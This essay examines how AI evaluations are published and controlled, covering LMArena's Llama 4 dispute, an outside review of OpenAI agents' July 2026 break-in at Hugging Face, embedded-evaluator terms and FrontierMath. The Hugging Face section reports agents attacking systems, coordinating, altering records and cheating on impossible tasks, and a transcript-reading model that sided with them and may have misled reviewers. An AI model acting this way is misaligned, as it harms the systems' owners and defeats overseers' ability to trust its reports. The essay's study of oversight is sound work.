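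Readers can therefore treat silence as bad news if they know that a result exists, that the developer could easily publish it, and that nothing else prevents publication. A missing score on a test that every competitor reports is suspicious, but outsiders can't infer anything from silence about an internal test they have never heard of. An evaluator's silence is also hard to interpret if a contract may require it.

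The theory also assumes that readers ask why a figure is missing. In laboratory games, Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people who received no number overestimated the hidden number on average, so the players who hid low numbers benefited. The theory further assumes that whatever the developer publishes is accurate. Publishing only the best of 27 scores would violate that assumption.

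### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Both kinds of selective reporting came up in 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous AI models a question and vote for the better answer. The site's operator, LMArena, converts the votes into scores and a ranking that developers often cite in their advertising.

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that its Maverick model had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it second on the leaderboard. The announcement noted that this score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

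After users complained, LMArena released more than 2,000 of the variant's match results, including the questions, both models' answers and the votes. Readers could see that the variant wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena also changed its rules and added the downloadable version to its leaderboard, where it came 32nd. Meta said it experimented with many custom variants, and denied training its models on test questions.

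The match results showed that people really had voted for the variant, so the dispute shifted from the calculation to what the result meant, particularly how much of a vote reflects style. But the release covered only the variant that Meta had chosen to announce, so readers could not learn from it how many others Meta had tried.

Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues investigated that in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published at the end of April. They collected matches from the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. By their count, which depends on the models having answered correctly, Meta had privately tested 27 variants in the months before the launch. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site.

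Singh and colleagues then tried the method themselves by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069. In a simulation, a developer could raise its best score by around 100 points by submitting ten variants. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's matches. A developer could use this data to train models that voters like.

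LMArena called the simulation flawed and disputed some of the other figures. It said that it had publicly described its private testing a year earlier and that the service was open to every developer, so those that submitted fewer models were not being treated unfairly. It also saw no point in publishing scores for unreleased models that people could not try.

LMArena was probably right that luck has a fairly small effect. If each variant got 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error would be about six points, and the best of 27 identical variants would score about 13 points too high. A gain of 100 points would have to come mostly from real differences between variants, and a developer is entitled to launch its best one. Luck also can't explain a fall from second to 32nd.

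Meta did not release the variant it had advertised to the public. This is a worse problem than a score inflated by luck, and Singh and colleagues' statistics did not address it. LMArena's objection to publishing scores for unreleased models also leaves part of Singh and colleagues' complaint unanswered, because LMArena could have stated how many variants each developer had tested without revealing anything about individual variants.

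### The review of the Hugging Face incident

Developers have even more control when outsiders need permission to see the evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their work in unusual detail.

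They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions on 29 July. Four were about which models were involved, what instructions they had received, what they did and how they reasoned. Two were about whether the agents had concealed their actions or worked together. OpenAI added the last question, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI also set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July, although its agents compromised parts of the company's own infrastructure after 13 July. Under the agreement, the reviewers could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.

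OpenAI originally planned for the reviewers to spend two days at its offices. During that visit, on 30 and 31 July, they started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen and asked for more. They received about 200 others, and the full record of the agents' messages arrived late on the last day. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how complete the material was.

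On 3 August, the reviewers sent OpenAI a list of the data that would settle that question, but offered to go ahead without it if they could state the limitation clearly. OpenAI chose to go ahead because assembling the data would take much longer. The reviewers returned on 5 and 6 August to study the material they already had, and concluded that their transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated their analysis and put the share at roughly 30%.

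OpenAI then invited the reviewers back for 15 and 16 August and provided about 1,200 transcripts, this time selected with a simple search much like one the reviewers had proposed. They already had some of these, so the total came to about 1,300. To test the new set, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They found the exact action for 93 messages and could link another six to an agent or its program. They estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

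The additional data substantially changed the report. The reviewers learned only on the third visit that some of the records were unreliable because agents had altered them. They would have missed this if the review had ended after two days, as OpenAI had planned.

The reviewers still could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They could talk to OpenAI's staff, and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but had no direct access to the company's infrastructure. The transcripts were far too long to read in full, so the reviewers relied on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident. The reviewers found that Sol made mistakes and often sided with the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

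METR took no payment, as usual, but the reviewers accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed from the start that the reviewers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from the published report. It also suggested changes unrelated to confidentiality, and the reviewers altered the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

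The reviewers marked many of the redactions. They noted, for example, that OpenAI had removed some context about how the unreleased model was trained and used. The private version contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. The reviewers paraphrased others in curly brackets. They did not release the transcripts, so readers cannot check whether the paraphrases are fair or whether the extracts are typical.

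The reviewers state at the top of the report that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This statement is useful because the reviewers could not honestly have included it if OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them describe the gap, and careful readers would have noticed its absence. But it covers only what OpenAI cut from the text, not the questions that the agreement excluded or the evidence that the reviewers never saw.

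### Whether the review was independent

Critics argued online that a report cannot be independent if the company under investigation chooses the questions and the dates and can delete text. They pointed out that METR and Redwood would also need OpenAI's goodwill to investigate the next incident. Some wanted something closer to an air-crash investigation, in which the airline cannot refuse to cooperate. Several praised the reviewers and objected only to the terms of the investigation.

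Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that the study was incomplete because the reviewers depended on AI agents. It quotes Greenblatt, who wrote after publication that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Greenblatt's remark matches what the reviewers say in their own report.

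The best evidence for the critics also comes from the reviewers. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's need to stay on good terms with AI companies affected their judgement while they were writing, editing and negotiating redactions. They say the same of their own wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They still stand by their findings, praise OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and consider the review an excellent precedent.

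The footnote makes the reviewers seem more honest and the report somewhat less reliable. Readers know that these concerns affected some decisions but not which ones. The concerns most likely affected tone and emphasis, since the reviewers still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, including that its first selections of transcripts had left out most of the relevant activity.

The public still learned a good deal from the report. It gave an outside count of the agents involved: about 1,200 were in contact with one another, and about 700 took part in the attack. It also showed that the test had contributed to the incident. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be broken into in the required way, and the reviewers found that agents with impossible tasks looked much harder for ways to cheat. OpenAI published its own account on the same day, but the reviewers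 had not seen it in advance and did not check its claims.

A review whose release the developer controls is much better evidence than the developer's own statement, but weaker than a review whose data others can examine. Calling it "independent" without explaining the developer's control can lead readers to assume that others can check the data.

### When the reviewer sees more than the public

Over the past year, METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it said that in some circumstances outside reviewers would see a Risk Report with few or no redactions and review it publicly. A reviewer who has both that version and the public one can tell readers whether the redacted passages support the company's conclusions.

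METR's own reports sometimes need a company's approval too. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which confidential information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies therefore influenced which evidence readers saw, though METR wrote the conclusions.

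METR can publish without a developer's consent if it tests models after their release. According to a list on its website, METR evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models with no involvement from their developers. But it learned nothing about how those developers use their models internally.

### The negotiations of autumn 2026

The terms of outside reviews became a public issue in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for evaluators to work inside AI companies and publish their main findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

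In private, both companies were asking for much more control, two people told Reuters for a report published on 13 October. As late as 5 October, both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that the evaluators' staff would take trade secrets to competitors. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone who worked inside one company from working inside another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

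Anthropic told Reuters that the claim about significant control did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it kept the right to approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports. It said its standard practice was to remove confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

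These answers are compatible with much of what the sources said. A right to approve new evaluators' reports is editorial control. A right to remove confidential information can have much the same effect, because a detail that would help a competitor may also be evidence that a model is dangerous. Another person familiar with past reviews told Reuters that this overlap had led to arguments and redactions.

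Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access, whether or not anyone tells them so, and that without common standards companies can use this access to influence what evaluators report. Her argument applies even if a contract gives the evaluator full control of the text.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun to get access similar to employees' and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not make everything public because some information was commercially sensitive and some could help people misuse its models. It would instead show this material to evaluators, who would share their evidence and conclusions.

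UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, reports that the researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It gave up any right to block METR's publications, and can ask for removals only in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal.

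METR was the only evaluator with these terms at the time. Anthropic has three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information than METR but can also publish without permission. At the lowest level, SecureBio and others carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

The difference matters when no report appears. If METR publishes nothing about a serious incident at Anthropic, readers can reasonably ask METR why, since Anthropic can't block publication. If SecureBio publishes nothing, the review may have found no problem, it may still be under way, or Anthropic may have refused permission. As in Dye's model, readers can't infer a refusal from the silence, because it may have an innocent explanation.

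### OpenAI's terms for its assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research and Transluce test how AI models behave, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them. OpenAI said public reports from independent assessors would give people a clearer view of how companies manage risk, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It also cited its commitments under the White House accord.

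Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will see a few models, selected internal tests and many transcripts. Transluce says this is not employee-level access. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove trade secrets and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if the most serious problem it finds is in one of them. The full version will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside the company's management would learn of such a problem.

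Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether its models try to undermine the company's control over them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the publication terms, under which Apollo will write two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because the finding is unfavourable.

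Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

The table compares the publication terms of the four arrangements with the most detail available.

| Review | What the company can keep out of the report | What the reviewers can tell the public about this |
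|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Whether OpenAI removed anything important to their conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Information in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | What kind of information Anthropic removed, and whether METR agrees |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Trade secrets, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |
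| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Confidential information, and employees' statements that nobody has confirmed | How removals and refusals limit the conclusions |

All four allow the reviewers to say something about what is missing. This improves on an ordinary confidentiality agreement because readers can treat a refusal as evidence. If Apollo reports that OpenAI would not confirm an employee's statement about a particular safeguard, readers will not know what the employee said, but they will know which safeguard to ask about. This right is less useful if companies refuse so often that refusals look routine.

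METR's terms at Anthropic are, on paper, the strongest in the table. But the description of them comes from the company's announcement and press summaries, and METR had only just started work. Readers can judge the terms better once METR has published something Anthropic would have preferred to keep private.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements and the choice of assessors, and points out that OpenAI made the agreements voluntarily. But he considers them a retreat from Altman's promise, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. He thinks Goodfire's project looks more like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

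Mother Jones is harsher, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide much of what the assessors examine or set different terms for each of them. It notes that Apollo can speak only to staff OpenAI selects, and that OpenAI describes METR's project as narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to a copy of the report on Head Topics (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). She said that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with something damaging to report may well decide not to contact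 Apollo.

OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list.

OpenAI reasonably argues that a first attempt need not include everything. The Hugging Face review became much more thorough after the reviewers complained about gaps, but that was because OpenAI agreed to invite them back. Under the November terms, OpenAI still decides whether Transluce gets any additional access. Transluce expects to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details.

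## What full release costs and how access can be restricted

Full release can spoil a test for later models or give an attacker instructions, so even evaluators who favour openness keep some material back. ISED, the Canadian government department, advises evaluators to be as transparent as possible by default, but to withhold datasets with hazardous contents, findings about how to get past a model's safeguards, and test questions that developers might train on. Companies also want to protect trade secrets and personal data, and preparing and reading the files takes work.

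### Contamination

Developers train language models on text from a large part of the internet, which may include any published test. Even a developer who filters out exact copies can use the published questions to generate similar ones and train on those. ISED therefore thinks evaluators can reduce the risk substantially only by withholding a large proportion of a test. Some evaluators add a "canary string", a unique piece of text, to the files they publish. A model that can reproduce the string has probably been trained on the file, but the check fails if someone has copied the questions without the string.

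An agent with web access may also come across the published dataset during the test, as The Decoder points out.

Contamination is a good reason to withhold tasks and answers, as well as transcripts, because they usually quote the questions, but it doesn't justify withholding scores, analysis code or per-run data that identify tasks only by number.

Even private questions are not completely safe, because many developers run their models only on their own servers and an evaluator has to send the questions there. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) say in *Position*, a paper on privacy in outside evaluations, that this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI puzzle test and not on the fully secret one. Epoch AI reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that, as a precaution, it ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on a different company's servers. Those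 servers failed so often that Epoch used a random sample of 100 problems instead of all 290, which made the score less precise.

### Who could see FrontierMath

Epoch AI's mathematics test, FrontierMath, shows the uses and limits of secrecy. Epoch launched it in November 2024 with hundreds of unpublished problems developed with more than 60 mathematicians. The best models solved less than 2% of them, according to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25%. Epoch released a new version of its paper the same day, thanking OpenAI for support that Epoch had not publicly mentioned before.

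The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* started a dispute in January 2025 by complaining that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying for their work. To prevent leaks, Epoch had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and not to email each other about the problems, but OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied under the post that this had been a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money until around the launch of o3. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* differs slightly, saying that Epoch needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly but could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

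According to the same statement, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any model on them and publish the results, but it could not show the questions or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Outsiders therefore needed OpenAI's consent to check the o3 score it had announced.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One reader told him to get that in writing, but a mathematician who had contributed problems doubted that a written promise would help much, because nobody could easily check whether OpenAI had kept it. Other readers pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems. It could test many experimental models on FrontierMath and develop the ones that did best, while its competitors had to wait for Epoch to test their finished models.

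### What the held-out problems showed

Epoch's main answer to these complaints was a held-out set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Besiroglu's reply gave the impression that this set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, had written that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer personally believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch could not vouch for it yet.

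In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. OpenAI's figure could still be correct, because the December model was a prerelease version and OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180 problems. Epoch thought OpenAI might also have used a better harness or more computing power. It had not been involved in OpenAI's test, so it could only suggest explanations.

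Epoch AI later published separate scores for two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| Model and problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where Epoch held them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 problems | 50% of 20 problems |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |
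| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |

A model that had trained on the solutions should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro did worse on those problems, and Epoch saw no evidence that it had benefited from OpenAI's access. For GPT-5.4 Pro, Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

These results are reassuring, but they don't rule out a modest advantage. The held-out problems in Tier 4 may be easier, which could hide an advantage on the others. Epoch could check this by comparing scores on the two groups for models from other developers, who have seen neither. In Tiers 1–3, the held-out group is so small that the gap would have to be about 15 points to be statistically significant. OpenAI also had the questions for both groups in those tiers, so the comparison shows only whether having the solutions helped.

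Secret problems can also overlap with published research. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, it had a random sample of the problems reviewed a second time and reported that about one in 20 needed correction. In October 2025, Epoch's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gave the original estimate as 7% and reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. In May 2026, Epoch posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the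 original 350.

If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected version of the benchmark, but their ranking hardly changed. The faulty version was therefore still useful for comparing models, but it understated their mathematical ability.

In October 2025, Epoch found that no model had ever solved 43% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3. It assumed an error rate of 10%, which it considered cautious, and estimated that about 20% of the problems were too hard for the models of the time. In the corrected version, Epoch fixed or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers (43%), so some of the problems that had seemed too hard were probably impossible to pass.

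Secrecy limited the number of people who could notice the faults. Outsiders found similar faults in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, because they had its questions and answers. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, tried its software on the chemistry and biology questions and noticed mistakes. With experts in those subjects, it then estimated that published research contradicted 29% of the answers to the text-only questions, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*.

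Publishing all of FrontierMath might not have exposed its errors much sooner. One of its public sample problems, in a set dated February 2025, contained a mistake that Epoch did not fix until January 2026. Several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, so few people would have had the time and skill to check many of them, even if all the questions had been public. Epoch also found and announced the errors itself, which counts against the idea that it used secrecy to hide them.

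Secrecy probably protected FrontierMath from contamination, but it may also have delayed the discovery of the benchmark's faults. Epoch could have reduced any delay by showing the problems to more mathematicians under confidentiality agreements, but it would have needed OpenAI's permission to share most of them.

### Hazards, trade secrets and personal data

The answer key to a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon may contain working instructions. A transcript in which someone gets past a model's safeguards shows others how to do the same. ISED says evaluators may share hazardous datasets with carefully vetted people with a legitimate need for them. The public can learn how the evaluator made and checked the dataset, and perhaps see invented examples. Evaluators can report weak safeguards to the developer or a government institute and publish only a description too general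 for an attacker to use.

The case for restricting access rests on what attackers could do, and ISED cites no attack that relied on a published evaluation. The lack of a cited example is only slightly reassuring, because such an attack would be hard to trace and nobody can withdraw instructions once they are online. The risk comes mostly from releasing tasks, answers and transcripts. Attackers may use scores to choose a model, but not to learn how to carry out an attack.

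Concern about trade secrets applies to different material. Bucknall and colleagues list what developers want to hide from competitors, including a model's internal design, its training methods and its techniques for using more computing power on hard questions. They cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so this knowledge is very valuable. A developer's own harness, settings and transcripts may reveal some of it, but a table of passes and failures on somebody else's test reveals very little.

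The same paper argues that evaluators need privacy from developers too. A developer that sees the questions can train on them, and one that knows the scoring method can build a model to satisfy it. The paper describes the conflict in terms of sets. P is the information that one side wants to keep private and R is what it needs from the other side, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when

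P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The developer and the evaluator each need something that the other wants to hide. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current arrangements neglect the evaluator's need for confidentiality. The FrontierMath case supports their argument, since the company with the most to gain from the answers had most of them. But the errors in FrontierMath show that an evaluator's secrecy can also do harm. An arrangement that suits both the developer and the evaluator can still leave the public unable to check either.

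Some of these conflicts are easy to resolve. For example, evaluators need to know which version of a model they are testing, but developers may not want to reveal how versions differ. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which reveals nothing about its design. People could then see whether two tests used the same version, as long as the developer assigned the identifiers honestly.

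Personal data are a weaker reason for secrecy in most evaluations, because the tasks and the people in them are invented. Privacy is a more serious concern if the transcripts come from real users or if an agent has copied data from live systems. In those cases, removing names may not be enough to protect people's privacy, as the American Cancer Society argued about its air pollution records.

### The work of preparing and reading a release

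In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Although this was a release of research rather than an evaluation, it shows how much work a large release creates for readers. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one argument that two others depended on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). It also revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of summaries, which is about 40 pages long, overwhelming.

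Confident mistakes add to the work of checking AI answers. First Proof is a set of ten unpublished research problems that 11 mathematicians posed to AI systems in February 2026. In the organisers' tests, the systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. For a later round, the organisers paid experts to spend two days together at Harvard grading the answers. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* quotes one organiser calling such grading "a painful, thankless task".

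Software can check that each step of a proof follows if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person still has to make sure that the Lean version states the right problem. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, AI translated 18 of the 68 problems into Lean, and some of the translations may contain errors. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced its Lean-checked manuscripts first.

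Most transcripts cannot be checked automatically the way Lean checks proofs. The reviewers of the Hugging Face incident used AI models to read transcripts, but the models were expensive to run and made mistakes. These problems are a reason to publish an index and a clear summary with the files, but a weak reason to publish nothing. Readers can ignore files they don't have time for, and a critic who needs only one transcript can go straight to it. Preparing the files is a more serious burden for a small evaluator, especially if somebody has to remove hazardous passages first.

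### Ways to restrict access

An evaluator can publish a few sample questions and keep the rest private. Epoch has made 12 FrontierMath problems public and lets readers see how models attempted them, but readers have to trust that the samples are typical. It also helps if the evaluator describes how it made the test, but FrontierMath's launch announcement described several stages of expert review and still put the error rate at about 5%.

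Approved readers can examine the private material itself, under conditions. Kirgis and colleagues, who argue for routine study of transcripts, want this kind of access for researchers when full publication is too risky. The public must then trust whoever chooses the readers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a newer set of unsolved problems, offers access to the programs that check answers. Epoch promises the same terms to everyone, with no exclusive access, which avoids the main complaint about its deal with OpenAI. But it charges a fee, which may exclude critics without much money.

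A stricter method is to let readers examine files in a secure room without taking copies. Another is to let them send questions or programs to the computer that holds the data and receive only the results. Remote queries work well if readers know what to look for. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a query can show whether a particular item is in a dataset but is probably not enough for an open-ended search for harmful material. For example, a reader might not have thought to ask whether agents were copying fixes from SWE-bench's change history. Readers must also trust that the computer holds the complete, genuine files, and its owner can see their questions unless the system hides them.

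Delaying release can prevent contamination if the material is sensitive only for a while. First Proof encrypted its solutions and released them on 13 February, after AI developers had had a week to work on the problems. Readers could then check the answers themselves. But releasing solutions can make the problems unusable for further testing, so the next round needs new ones. A longer delay could suit FrontierMath. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 in June 2026, so the old problems are now less useful as a test, and publishing them would let outsiders study what went wrong. OpenAI would have to agree to the release of the problems it owns.

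Hashes can make a delay more trustworthy. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. One common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters however long the file is. Changing a single letter gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

Suppose an evaluator runs a test 500 times and publishes the hash of each transcript on the same day, but keeps the transcripts private. Two years later, it gives one transcript to an auditor. If the auditor recalculates the hash and it matches the published one, nobody has changed the transcript since the hash was published. The list of hashes also fixes the number of transcripts, so the evaluator cannot drop an embarrassing one unnoticed. If a file contains only a short answer, the evaluator should add a long random string before calculating the hash, or people could try likely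 answers until one matches.

A hash gives no evidence of what happened before it was published. The evaluator could already have altered a transcript or left out bad runs. A developer could test 27 variants of a model and publish hashes for only the best one. Hashes therefore work best when the evaluator announces the number of runs in advance and software automatically publishes a hash as each run ends.

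### Confidentiality and embarrassment

Critics of secrecy argue that companies can use broad confidentiality claims to hide embarrassing material along with dangerous material. Bucknall and colleagues, who defend privacy in evaluations, partly agree, noting that developers may keep training data secret to avoid copyright claims or to hide mishandling of data. A developer may also have a commercial reason to be vague about model versions, because it could then send evaluators a cautious model and sell a more useful one.

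Keeping FrontierMath's questions secret, for example, protected the test. Secrecy about OpenAI's role did nothing to protect the questions, and it prevented contributors and readers from considering a conflict of interest.

Other cases are harder to judge because the same passage can be both dangerous to publish and embarrassing to the company. Details of a model's safeguards may help attackers get past them and also show that the safeguards are poor. Only someone who has seen the original text, as the reviewers of the Hugging Face incident had, can tell whether the company had a good reason to remove a passage.

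## Proposed conditions for release that earns trust

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, asked in 2012 for data to be accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable. AI evaluators have since proposed much more detailed terms for outside testing, and these four criteria are a good way to check what the public would get from those terms.

### The Royal Society's four requirements

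Accessible data are easy to find and obtain. A published score should link to the files behind it. If only approved readers can see some of those files, the evaluator should publish the rules for requesting access.

Data are intelligible when the people who want to check them can understand them. Each column of the per-run data needs an explanation, including how crashes and cheating by the model are recorded. The Royal Society also recognised that different readers need different explanations, so a minister might want a two-page summary, while a statistician might want the analysis code.

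Data are assessable if readers can judge how far to trust them. To do that, readers need to know who ran the test, who paid for it, which settings the evaluator tried and discarded, and what the developer withheld.

Usable data can serve purposes its publisher never had in mind. METR was able to ask software maintainers to judge AI repairs from Epoch AI's SWE-bench runs because Epoch had published the repairs as well as the scores.

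A release may meet some of these requirements and fail others. The outside report on the Hugging Face incident is clear and unusually frank about its limits, so it is intelligible and largely assessable. But the reviewers did not publish the transcripts, so nobody else can use them.

Whether data are usable also depends on what readers can afford, since a public harness does little for a researcher who cannot pay to run it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government institutes. For a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the work, and the published record does not show Kenya running any models. In the African projects, teams that designed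 a test without controlling the computing power and model access never had more than partial independence. The sample is small and comes from published documents.

### The evaluators' own terms

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve organisations that want to improve independent testing. In 2025 it published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations, with a checklist for evaluators to fill in. In September 2026, after several AI companies had called for evaluators to work inside them, the forum published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The table compares the two documents on four points.

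| | AEF-1 | Open letter |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Enough to assess the characteristic under test, with at least open-ended queries to the model, plus enough time and computing power | The same as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff |
| Funding and control | The developer does not control the evaluator's organisation or finances | No AI company owns or governs the evaluator, has other significant business with it, or makes payment depend on the findings |
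| Conflicts of interest | The evaluator discloses them | The evaluator discloses them and takes steps to reduce them |
| Publication | The evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results | The evaluator has full editorial control and can release evidence as well as findings |

The letter asks for more than AEF-1 on every point, but AEF-1 has a checklist that evaluators can already fill in. According to the letter, METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use the standard.

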